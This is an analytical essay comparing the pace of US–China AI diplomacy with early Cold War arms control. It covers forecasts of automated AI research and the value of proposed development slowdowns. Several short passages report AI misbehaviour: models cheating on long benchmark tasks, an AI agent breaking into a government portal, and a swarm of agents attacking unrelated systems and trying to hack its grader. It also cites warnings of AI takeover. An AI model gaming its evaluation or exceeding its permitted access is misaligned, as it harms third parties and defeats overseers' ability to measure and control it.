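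After METR's assessment, some forecasts predicted that AI research would be automated much sooner. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR's *Notes* lists a forecast from February, before the assessment, in which a simplified version of the AI Futures model put 99 percent automation of AI research at about 2032.

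At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. His warning implies that AI could be powerful enough to take control by late 2029, but it is not a median estimate of when such AI will arrive.

Other forecasters have expected a much longer wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave about 2045 as his median date for AI that could do all remote work. He made this estimate before the recent evidence of acceleration.

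Forecast timelines have shortened since 2023, but not steadily, and the AI Futures Project at one point lengthened its own. The size of the change is hard to judge because both the questions and the people answering them differ. The 2023 survey covered thousands of published researchers, while most of the 2026 forecasts come from a few people who follow AI progress closely, many of whom already expected it to be fast.

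### Why no single measure is enough

Benchmarks stop being informative once models can do most of their tasks. METR tried to get around this in November 2026 by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update's title describes capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Cheating also makes the longest time horizons look better than they are. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate.

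Models improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. Choosing a research direction provides no such signal. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

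Practical usefulness also lags behind test scores. METR's staff found that software project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code fixes that had passed automated tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. His benchmark figures are converted from scores on the Epoch index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a large gap is plausible because real research tasks are messier than METR's. Practical performance can still improve quickly from a low level, as shown by the doubling of OpenAI's success rate in seven months.

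Even a controlled experiment may no longer show clearly how much AI speeds up software developers. METR tried to measure this by having developers do some tasks without AI. By February 2026, more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without it (METR, 2026). The refusals probably made the estimated speed-up too low. METR thought developers were gaining more from AI than in early 2025, but its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

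## AI diplomacy and the early Cold War compared

The United States and China agreed on an incident channel 46 months after ChatGPT's release. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline, the same step on the scale, 215 months after the first atomic test. AI diplomacy reached that step almost five times as fast in calendar time. Measuring time in doublings of the technology instead of months removes most of the difference, because AI has improved so quickly.

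### The calendar count

The table gives the time from each start date, rounded to the nearest month. The AI events are those in which the United States and China acted without other governments. Unfinished intervals run to 5 December 2026.

| Step | Nuclear event | From first test, July 1945 | From first Soviet test, August 1949 | AI event | From ChatGPT, November 2022 | From Bletchley, November 2023 |
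|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First official talks | Moscow meeting, December 1945 | 5 | Already reached | Geneva talks, May 2024 | 17 | 6 |
| 2. Joint declaration | Moscow communiqué, December 1945 | 5 | Already reached | Lima statement, November 2024 | 24 | 13 |
| 3. Agreed channel | Hotline memorandum, June 1963 | 215 | 166 | Incident channel, September 2026 | 46 | 35 |
| 4. Working channel | Hotline in service, August 1963 | 217 | 168 | **Not reached** | 48 so far | 37 so far |
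| 5. Binding agreement | Hotline memorandum, June 1963 | 215 | 166 | **Not reached** | 48 so far | 37 so far |
| 6. Verified limits | ABM Treaty in force, October 1972 | 327 | 277 | **Not reached** | 48 so far | 37 so far |

The hotline agreement came 17 years and 11 months after the first American nuclear test, just under 14 years after the first Soviet test, and just under eight months after the Cuban crisis. The incident channel came just under 3 years and 10 months (1,396 days) after the release of ChatGPT and just under 2 years and 11 months (1,060 days) after the Bletchley summit.

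AI diplomacy was slower at the start. The Moscow communiqué came five months after the first atomic test, whereas the Geneva talks came 17 months after ChatGPT's release. The Bletchley summit might be a fairer comparison because the Moscow meeting included Britain, but it still came 11 months after the release.

AI diplomacy's lead comes entirely from the time it took to get from a first declaration to a channel, which was 22 months for Washington and Beijing and seventeen and a half years for Washington and Moscow. One likely reason is that the Americans and Chinese had a model to copy. The idea was so familiar by 2026 that the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* described the new channel as "nuclear-hotline-style". The two governments also had regular trade consultations to which they could add AI.

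If the comparison included agreements among many states, two of the nuclear dates would be earlier. The IAEA Statute bound both superpowers 144 months after the first nuclear test, and the Antarctic Treaty set a verified limit after 191 months. Including such agreements would not fill any of the gaps on the AI side, where no treaty binds both leading powers.

Despite the three missing steps, AI diplomacy is not yet slower than early Cold War arms control. ChatGPT is now as old as the atomic bomb was in July 1949, when the Baruch Plan had failed and the hotline was fourteen years away. To match the Cold War's pace, counting from ChatGPT's release, the United States and China would need a binding agreement by November 2040 and verified limits by February 2050, a schedule that few people worried about advanced AI would find reassuring.

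### Other start dates

The size of AI diplomacy's lead depends on the start and end dates chosen. In the table, a ratio of 4.7 means that the nuclear interval was 4.7 times as long as the AI interval.

| Nuclear interval | Days | AI interval | Days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission to hotline | About 8,950 | Transformer paper to channel | About 3,390 | 2.6 |
| First test to hotline | 6,548 | ChatGPT to channel | 1,396 | 4.7 |
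| First Soviet test to hotline | 5,043 | Bletchley to channel | 1,060 | 4.8 |
| First test to accident agreement of 1971 | 9,572 | ChatGPT to channel | 1,396 | 6.9 |
| Moscow communiqué to hotline | 6,384 | Geneva talks to channel | 865 | 7.4 |
| American proposal to hotline | 190 | American proposal to channel | 6 | 32 |

The lowest ratio comes from starting both counts at a scientific advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that uses the comparison, describes several studies of the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first nuclear test. Scientists knew during those years that a bomb was theoretically possible, and some tried to control or prevent its development. A rough AI counterpart to the discovery of fission is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in June 2017.

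The highest ratio deserves the least weight because officials may have discussed the channel privately before Bessent proposed it. First ideas are also hard to date. PNND, a network of parliamentarians who support nuclear disarmament, traces ideas and drafts for a hotline to 1954, four years before the earliest suggestion that Miller mentions.

AI diplomacy is faster in all six rows, but counting from the Cuban missile crisis would reverse the result. The hotline took 235 days from the end of the crisis, about a sixth of the time from ChatGPT to the incident channel. That comparison is unfair because it starts one count with an emergency and the other with a new product. It also leaves out seventeen years in which the superpowers failed to agree on a hotline.

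A fair comparison would need an AI emergency. No dispute over AI has brought two nuclear powers close to war, though the journalist Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote during Xi's visit to Washington that many people were comparing the AI race to that crisis. The closest thing to an AI emergency may be the OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government portal in June 2026, but Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold talks a month earlier.

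### Announcements and working mechanisms

The details of the September 2026 agreement are still to be settled, so it resembles the Soviet acceptance of the hotline proposal on 5 April 1963 more than the memorandum the two sides signed 76 days later. Using the April date lowers the ratio only from 4.7 to 4.6, because 76 days is a small part of eighteen years.

AI diplomacy has not yet produced a working mechanism. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described the US–China incident channel as something the two governments would create, according to The Straits Times. They have moved faster on trade. The White House announced a US–China Board of Trade after the Beijing summit in May, and the board was operating by the week of Xi's visit, about four months later, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. If the incident channel took as long,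 it would open in late January 2027.

A delay of that length would hardly affect the comparison, since the hotline would still have taken more than four times as long from the first test to its first message. The satellite hotline took about 2,300 days to enter service. A similar delay would cut the ratio to 1.8, and the line would open in early 2033.

### AI doublings between Bletchley and the incident channel

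The UN panel's estimate that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months gives a range for the period between Bletchley and the September agreement:

34.8 months ÷ 7 = 5.0 doublings, or 32-fold growth

34.8 months ÷ 4 = 8.7 doublings, or about 400-fold growth

METR's estimated doubling times for each part of the period (210 days for the end of 2023, 185 for 2024, 135 for January to August 2025 and 129 since then) give a total of 7.1 doublings, or roughly 140-fold growth. Comparing the best models' time horizons directly, from about 5 minutes to an extrapolated 42 hours, gives a rougher figure of 9.0 doublings.

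Even routine diplomatic delays are long relative to AI progress. The Beijing summit in May 2026 and the talks in New York were 129 days apart, which is METR's current estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI systems can complete to double.

### The American warhead stockpile

The number of nuclear weapons also grew quickly. Figures up to 1961 come from the U.S. Department of Energy's 1993 fact sheet *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and later figures from the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

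| Year | American warheads | Doublings since 1945 | Events of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | First test, Moscow communiqué |
| 1946 | 9 | 2.2 | Baruch Plan |
| 1949 | 170 | 6.4 | First Soviet test |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 9.2 | "Atoms for Peace" speech |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 11.8 | Testing moratorium begins |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 13.4 | Moratorium ends |
| 1963 | 28,133 | 13.8 | Hotline, Limited Test Ban Treaty |
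| 1967 | 31,255 | 13.9 | Largest stockpile |
| 1972 | 26,516 | 13.7 | ABM Treaty |

The American nuclear stockpile grew from 2 warheads in 1945 to 28,133 in 1963, roughly a 14,000-fold increase. It doubled almost fourteen times before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline, on average once every 16 months or slightly less.

The moratorium of 1958 to 1961, during which the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear bombs, was one of the period's few successes. It did not stop production, and the American stockpile tripled while it lasted. The United States built more than 7,000 bombs in 1960 alone.

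Outsiders could not follow this growth at the time. The US government kept its totals for 1949 to 1961 secret until 1993, and the Pentagon released those for later years in 2010, according to FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. Older unofficial estimates, reproduced in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, start at 6 warheads and reach 29,459 in 1963, which is 12.3 doublings. Most of the difference from the official count comes from the first year, because starting at six warheads instead of two removes more than one and a half doublings.

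### The two counts together

| Interval | Months | What doubled | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test to hotline | 215 | American warheads | 13.8 |
| ChatGPT to incident channel | 46 | AI task length | 6.6 to 11.5 |
| First Soviet test to hotline | 166 | American warheads | 7.4 |
| First Soviet test to hotline | 166 | Soviet warheads (unofficial estimate) | 12.0 |
| Bletchley to incident channel | 35 | AI task length | 5.0 to 8.7 |

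If we count from the first nuclear test and the release of ChatGPT, AI diplomacy was 4.7 times as fast as early arms control when measured in months, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast when measured in doublings. If we count from the first Soviet test and the Bletchley summit, and use American warheads to measure doublings, AI diplomacy was somewhere between 1.5 times as fast and slightly slower. Using Soviet warheads would give AI diplomacy a larger lead, but the Soviet stockpile started from a single bomb in 1949, so the number of doublings depends even more on the first year.

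Between ChatGPT's release and the incident channel, AI task length doubled as many times as the American nuclear stockpile had by some year from 1949 to 1957. The year depends on the estimate of AI's doubling time. A hotline agreed in that year would have been early by Cold War standards, but the United States would already have had between about 190 and 5,700 warheads.

Although the totals do not show it, the negotiators of 1963 had the advantage of a nearly stable American stockpile. It was close to its peak and grew by only 10 percent, or 0.14 doublings, between 1962 and 1963, so the number of weapons at issue barely changed in the eight months from the Cuban crisis to the hotline. AI task length, by contrast, doubles once or twice in eight months and shows no sign yet of being close to levelling off.

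### Whether warheads and task length are comparable

A time horizon measures how capable a single model is, so the average power of a warhead may be a closer match for it than the number of warheads. The 1993 fact sheet also gives the stockpile's total explosive power, which works out to an average of 20 kilotons per warhead in 1945 and about 570 in 1963, a 28-fold increase.

| Measure of the American arsenal | 1945 | 1963 | Doublings |
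|---|---|---|---|
| Average power per warhead | 0.02 megatons | 0.57 megatons | 4.8 |
| Number of warheads | 2 | 28,133 | 13.8 |
| Total explosive power | 0.04 megatons | 15,977 megatons | 18.6 |

AI diplomacy looks worse than nuclear diplomacy if the nuclear arsenal is measured by average power, because task length doubled at least 6.6 times between ChatGPT and the incident channel. It looks much better if the arsenal is measured by total explosive power. All three figures describe the same arsenal over the same years, so the number of doublings does not show which diplomats fell further behind. Both fell a long way behind, since even the slowest-growing of these measures had increased 28-fold before the rivals agreed on a channel.

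Conversely, one could count AI systems as one counts warheads, perhaps by the number of agents running at once or the computing power available to them. That measure would include the spread of AI as well as its improvement, and would probably give more doublings over the same period.

Doublings also differ in their consequences. The American stockpile doubled more than six times between 1945 and 1949, adding 168 warheads, while two doublings between 1957 and 1961 added 16,686. For AI it is harder to say which doublings matter most. Sullivan notes that governments "basically knew what [they] were dealing with" in nuclear weapons, even if a weapon might be somewhat larger or its missile faster, while views on how far AI will go range from a normal technology to an explosion of superintelligence within a few years. If AI came to do most AI research by itself, one more doubling of task length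 could matter more than all the earlier ones.

The American stockpile alone is a misleading measure of the arms growth that diplomats faced after 1963. It was 6 percent smaller in 1972 than when the hotline was set up, but in those nine years the Soviet Union built up its missile force and the United States moved to MIRVs.

### Other published comparisons

Most writers who compare the two periods measure something other than the time to a first channel. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI, counts from the first use of nuclear weapons in 1945 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. That is almost 23 years, five more than passed between the first nuclear test and the hotline. The paper has good reason to leave out the hotline, since its comparison concerns comprehensive arms control, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit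 the superpowers' own arsenals. Counting to the ABM Treaty, which did, would add about four years.

The same paper gives chemical weapons as an example with a much longer interval. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and states banned its use ten years later in the Geneva Protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993, 78 years after that first use. The length of the interval therefore depends on which agreement is counted.

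*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) covers only the sixth step on the scale. It finds more than a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements in over fifty years, or roughly one every four years. AI diplomacy has not yet produced an agreement of this kind, and neither had US–Soviet nuclear diplomacy after the same number of years.

Some writers doubt that the pace of diplomacy should be measured from the technology's arrival. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that governments negotiated the chemical and nuclear treaties after seeing the weapons used, whereas rules for transformative AI might have to be in place before anyone deploys it. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about superintelligence and adds that the danger of a nuclear explosion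 is much easier to explain. If these writers are right, the deadline for agreeing on rules is an unknown future date, and counting the months since ChatGPT's release does little to show whether there is enough time.

The Cold War bans on military bases in Antarctica and on nuclear weapons in orbit are partial precedents for acting early, but the governments that agreed to them already knew what nuclear weapons could do.

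## Whether diplomacy by small steps is too slow for AI

On 10 November 2026, with the incident channel still to be set up, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. If they are even roughly right, diplomacy by small steps looks too slow. The argument has three premises:

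1. The United States and China will accept limits on AI only after they have built trust in stages.
2. Those stages take years.
3. AI powerful enough to need limits may arrive sooner.

Limits may therefore come too late, unless governments skip some stages or developers slow down.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* applies similar reasoning to American law. Amodei had recommended that legislators start with transparency requirements and use the resulting evidence to write stricter rules later. The article calls this approach "dangerously naive" for someone who expects powerful AI within one or two years. Amodei shares some of this concern, and in another essay he called the policy apparatus "slow and rickety" and worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind AI's progress.

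### AI limits at the pace of SALT

SALT took 1,952 days, more than five years, from President Johnson's first letter to the signing. If the United States or China proposed a limit on AI on 5 December 2026 and the negotiations took as long, the two governments would sign in April 2032. The table applies other Cold War intervals to the same start date.

| Cold War interval | Days | Projected signature |
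|---|---|---|
| Hotline, from proposal | 190 | June 2027 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, from Western draft | 343 | November 2027 |
| SALT, from opening of talks | 921 | June 2029 |
| SALT, from Johnson's letter | 1,952 | April 2032 |
| SALT, from freeze proposal of January 1964 | About 3,050 | April 2035 |

An agreement in April 2032 would come more than four years after the superhuman researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. It would also come after 2030, the year by which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But it would come about 13 years before Ege Erdil's median date for AI that can do all remote work, and 15 years before the date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical of the shorter forecasts.

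For an agreement negotiated at the pace of SALT to be signed by the end of 2027, one of the governments would have had to propose it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. Even at the pace of the 1963 test ban, an agreement would not be ready to sign until November 2027, which leaves almost no margin on the shortest timelines. In an interview that Mowshowitz describes, Paul Christiano said AI could take over within six to twelve months, and the later end of that range is also November 2027.

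SALT is only one case, and some of its delays had little to do with missiles. The invasion of Czechoslovakia and Nixon's policy review together delayed the start of talks by more than a year. AI talks could suffer similar delays. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so on the SALT timetable his successor would inherit the negotiations less than halfway through. If METR's current estimate of the doubling time holds, the length of tasks AI can complete would have doubled about fifteen times by April 2032. Negotiators would have trouble writing a limit that still made sense when they signed it.

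### Whether a crisis would speed things up

Arms control agreements came at uneven intervals, so the average interval may be a poor guide to the next agreement. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline memorandum and the test ban within 281 days of the Cuban missile crisis. They signed another five agreements in 239 days between September 1971 and May 1972. Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals*, traces confidence-building measures to the crises over Berlin and Cuba, after which the superpowers looked for ways to keep the next one from getting out of control. An AI crisis might have the same effect.

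However, both bursts drew on years of earlier talks, and the United States and China have no draft limits on AI to take up after a crisis. Supporters of small steps can reasonably argue that this supports their approach, because officials could prepare such a draft in regular talks. But the officials would have to discuss limits, which they have not publicly done.

A crisis could also leave too little time for diplomacy. In September 2026, members of an unofficial US–China dialogue warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Leaders could then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). By contrast, the Cuban missile crisis lasted long enough for Kennedy and Khrushchev to exchange letters.

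Another incident, in the summer of 2026, may be an example of a less dangerous warning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He cited the incident as one of two reasons to slow AI development, but it has not led to any US–China limits.

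### Whether limits require trust

The case for building trust first is weaker than it looks. The hotline did little to bring about limits on missiles, and SALT became possible because each side could watch the other's launchers from space. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable AI pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. If she is right, the two governments could skip some of the confidence-building and start on verification now.

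But verification would take time too, because the governments would have to agree on how much to reveal. Daley works through a demanding example, in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power. Laboratories and cloud companies would have to keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was building without capping it.

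Daley argues that the problems of verification make each other worse. More access gives inspectors more confidence but may expose secrets. Better AI analysis helps them catch cheating, but it also lets them infer more about everything else they see. If negotiators restrict access to protect secrets, some uncertainty remains, and opponents at home can use it to demand more assurance. An AI agreement would raise many more questions like the 1963 dispute over the number of inspections, so relying on verification instead of trust may not shorten the delay, even though the reason for it would be different.

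### What small measures can do without a treaty

Small measures may be worth having even if they never lead to limits. An article in Lawfare recommends the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accident agreement as models, partly because Washington and Beijing could copy them without first settling their dispute over chip exports. It argues that an AI hotline could help prevent accidents and unintended escalation. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* also favours first steps that require little of either side, in the hope that each would respond with steps of its own.

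Lonergan makes the best case for judging the 2026 agreement by this standard. In her view, both countries must weigh their competition for military and economic advantage from AI against a shared fear that it could draw them into a war neither wants. Beijing also worries that AI might threaten the Communist Party's rule. A dialogue and a warning channel can reduce the risk of misunderstanding without requiring either side to stop competing, so on her account it makes little sense to call these measures failed arms control.

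Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a related reason for starting with less than a treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to the paper, states are unlikely to be able to rebuild the old treaty system now that there are three leading nuclear powers with unresolved disputes. But it finds that cooperation on AI outside traditional arms control has already modestly reduced nuclear risks. If even nuclear treaties are this hard to conclude, a faster AI treaty may not be a realistic alternative to small steps.

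The record of US–China hotlines is discouraging, however. The two countries agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008, added video in 2015 and set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016. War on the Rocks reports that when tensions became dangerous, these links generally failed to work as Washington had expected. In 2022, China cut off direct military dialogue with the United States, according to The Watch, a military magazine. The incident channel might do better in one respect, because a government that had lost control of an AI agent would want to tell its rival that it was not attacking. It would have much less reason to do so if it feared being blamed or exposing a weakness.

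Whether Lonergan's standard is high enough depends on the danger in question. If the main danger is that Washington mistakes an AI accident for a Chinese attack, a reliable channel deals with much of the problem. It would do little about an AI that its own developers could not control. A government could use the channel to warn its rival, but neither government would have agreed to stop building such systems. The "too slow" argument is mostly about this second danger, so Lonergan's case does not refute it. But it does show that the September agreement should not be judged a failure for containing no limits.

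### Whether institutions will slow AI's effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to adapt more slowly. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to test new drugs. On this view, diplomats have more time than forecasts of AI capabilities suggest, because a powerful model takes time to change society after a company has trained it.

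Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that tests with clear right answers are a good guide to how close AI is to automating AI research. In their first experiments with longer, messier work, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. The researchers do not rule out automated research and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

The argument works well for changes that depend on people adopting AI, such as its effects on hospitals or the labour market, but less well for harm that doesn't require the victim to adopt it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, did not have to wait for the organisations they attacked to reform their procedures. Slow institutions also delay diplomacy, not just AI adoption, since foreign ministries are institutions too.

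Kapoor and colleagues draw a different lesson from short timelines. They want governments to make society more resilient to AI in general, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Better protection of computer networks would help against an attack from any country, and a government could start on it without a treaty. It would not replace an agreement on military AI, but it would reduce the harm if one came late.

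### The case for acting early

Another reply is that, because diplomacy is slow, it should begin before a technology matures. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can write rules, so decisions about whether and how to release a model affect security before governments have acted. The organisers of the initiative described in the article want governments, companies and security experts to shape AI together before "today’s choices become tomorrow’s constraints", in the words of Arms Control Today, which published the article.

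The bans covering Antarctica and outer space offer some support for acting early, and so does the missed chance to stop MIRVs. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026), who used a database of arms control agreements, believe military AI may be in a similar early period. They think states should act once the risks are visible but before armed forces depend on autonomous systems. They recommend that willing governments form a coalition instead of waiting for consensus at the UN.

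A coalition could move faster, but it might leave out the countries that matter most, just as the A Coruña principles on military AI lack American and Chinese support. Governments are also reluctant to give up a weapon whose value they do not yet know. Both superpowers could see that they were giving up little in Antarctica and in space, but few officials in Washington or Beijing think that about the next generation of AI.

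There is more agreement about developing tools for control in advance. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world lacks such tools. A method for checking how a data centre uses its chips would be useful whether negotiations took one year or ten, and engineers could work on it before governments agreed on a limit. This would shorten the technical part of the delay, but not the part caused by each side's fear of exposing its secrets.

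### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

The Cold War intervals are useful only if AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons. The obvious difference is that AI is software, so a model can exist in many copies and satellites cannot photograph its abilities. The computers that train the largest models are easier to find. Daley points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that specially designed chips could one day provide proof of how they had been used without revealing the details of the training. An agreement could therefore count computing power instead of models, much as SALT counted launchers instead of warheads. It would share SALT's weakness, since developers could keep making better use of the computing power they were allowed.

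A second difference is that private companies build the most advanced AI. In the Cold War, a government that signed a limit on missiles already controlled the missiles. The US government would have to make companies comply, probably through legislation, which could add to the delay. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which American companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes internal safety controls and external audits. But nothing in it legally compels the companies to act, according to Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*. However, a company can act without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic committed in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and by late November it had begun working with them, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

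The most serious doubt is whether the leading country wants to negotiate yet. Mahmood, a columnist for Pakistan's Express Tribune, reports that American companies are by some estimates six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and that some US policymakers want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate. They think tighter export controls would persuade Beijing to accept a deal soon, for fear of a worse one later. Even if Chinese AI stopped improving, the lead would take another twelve to eighteen months to reach two years. If Chinese companies advanced at half the American pace, it would take two to three years. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI research could be automated before talks began.

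China might also refuse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants Washington to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that slows both countries. The Soviet Union was in a comparable position in 1967 and kept building missiles before it agreed to talk.

Mahmood claims that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms was either between equals or came after one side decided that it could not win. The claim is hard to test, because almost any agreement between unequal countries could fit the second description. But rough equality clearly helped SALT. Daley concludes more cautiously that the comparison with nuclear arms control is "methodological, not strategic". Arms control scholarship can help negotiators design inspections, but some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting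 their vulnerability. A country that expects a lasting monopoly from AI would have little reason to accept even a system of warnings.

Some writers do not want limits on AI at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to increase a state's power, which they say is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. If they are right, slow progress towards a treaty is no loss. For people who do want limits, doubts about the Cold War comparison mostly strengthen the "too slow" argument, because AI talks might move even more slowly than SALT, whose pace was already too slow for the shortest AI forecasts.

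### Whether slowing development could buy time

If diplomacy cannot go much faster, developers could slow down. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make their models safer. He proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate how fast they develop AI and that their governments then try to reach an understanding with China. He rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

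On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

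Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week pause in Anthropic's pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, including work that uses AI to improve AI.

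Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model from Lifland's group and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

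The table compares these delays with the time diplomats have needed.

| Slowdown | Time gained | Diplomatic interval for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | American proposal to announced incident channel: 6 days |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Hotline signature to first use: 71 days |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Beijing summit to New York talks: 129 days |
| US pause that uses up its lead over China | 6 to 12 months | Hotline proposal to signature: 190 days |
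| Amodei's "year or two" | 12 to 24 months | Test ban draft to signature: 343 days |

None of these slowdowns would gain enough time to negotiate an agreement at SALT's pace. The 60-day wait, the strongest specific measure in the table, would gain about as much time as the two governments took in 2026 to begin talks after agreeing to hold them.

Voluntary slowdowns are also hard for a rival to check. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of training, as it might have done anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a deception. Chinese officials would have even less information than these readers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

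Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of how this might go well, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. That would leave time for two consecutive negotiations as long as SALT.

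A delay until 2040 would itself require an agreement with China. The United States could pause alone for perhaps six to twelve months before it lost its lead, and would need at least a temporary first agreement in that time to keep the pause going. The hotline and the test ban show that rivals can sometimes conclude an agreement that quickly, but neither needed inspections. A joint pause would have to limit what both countries most want to build, and each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.
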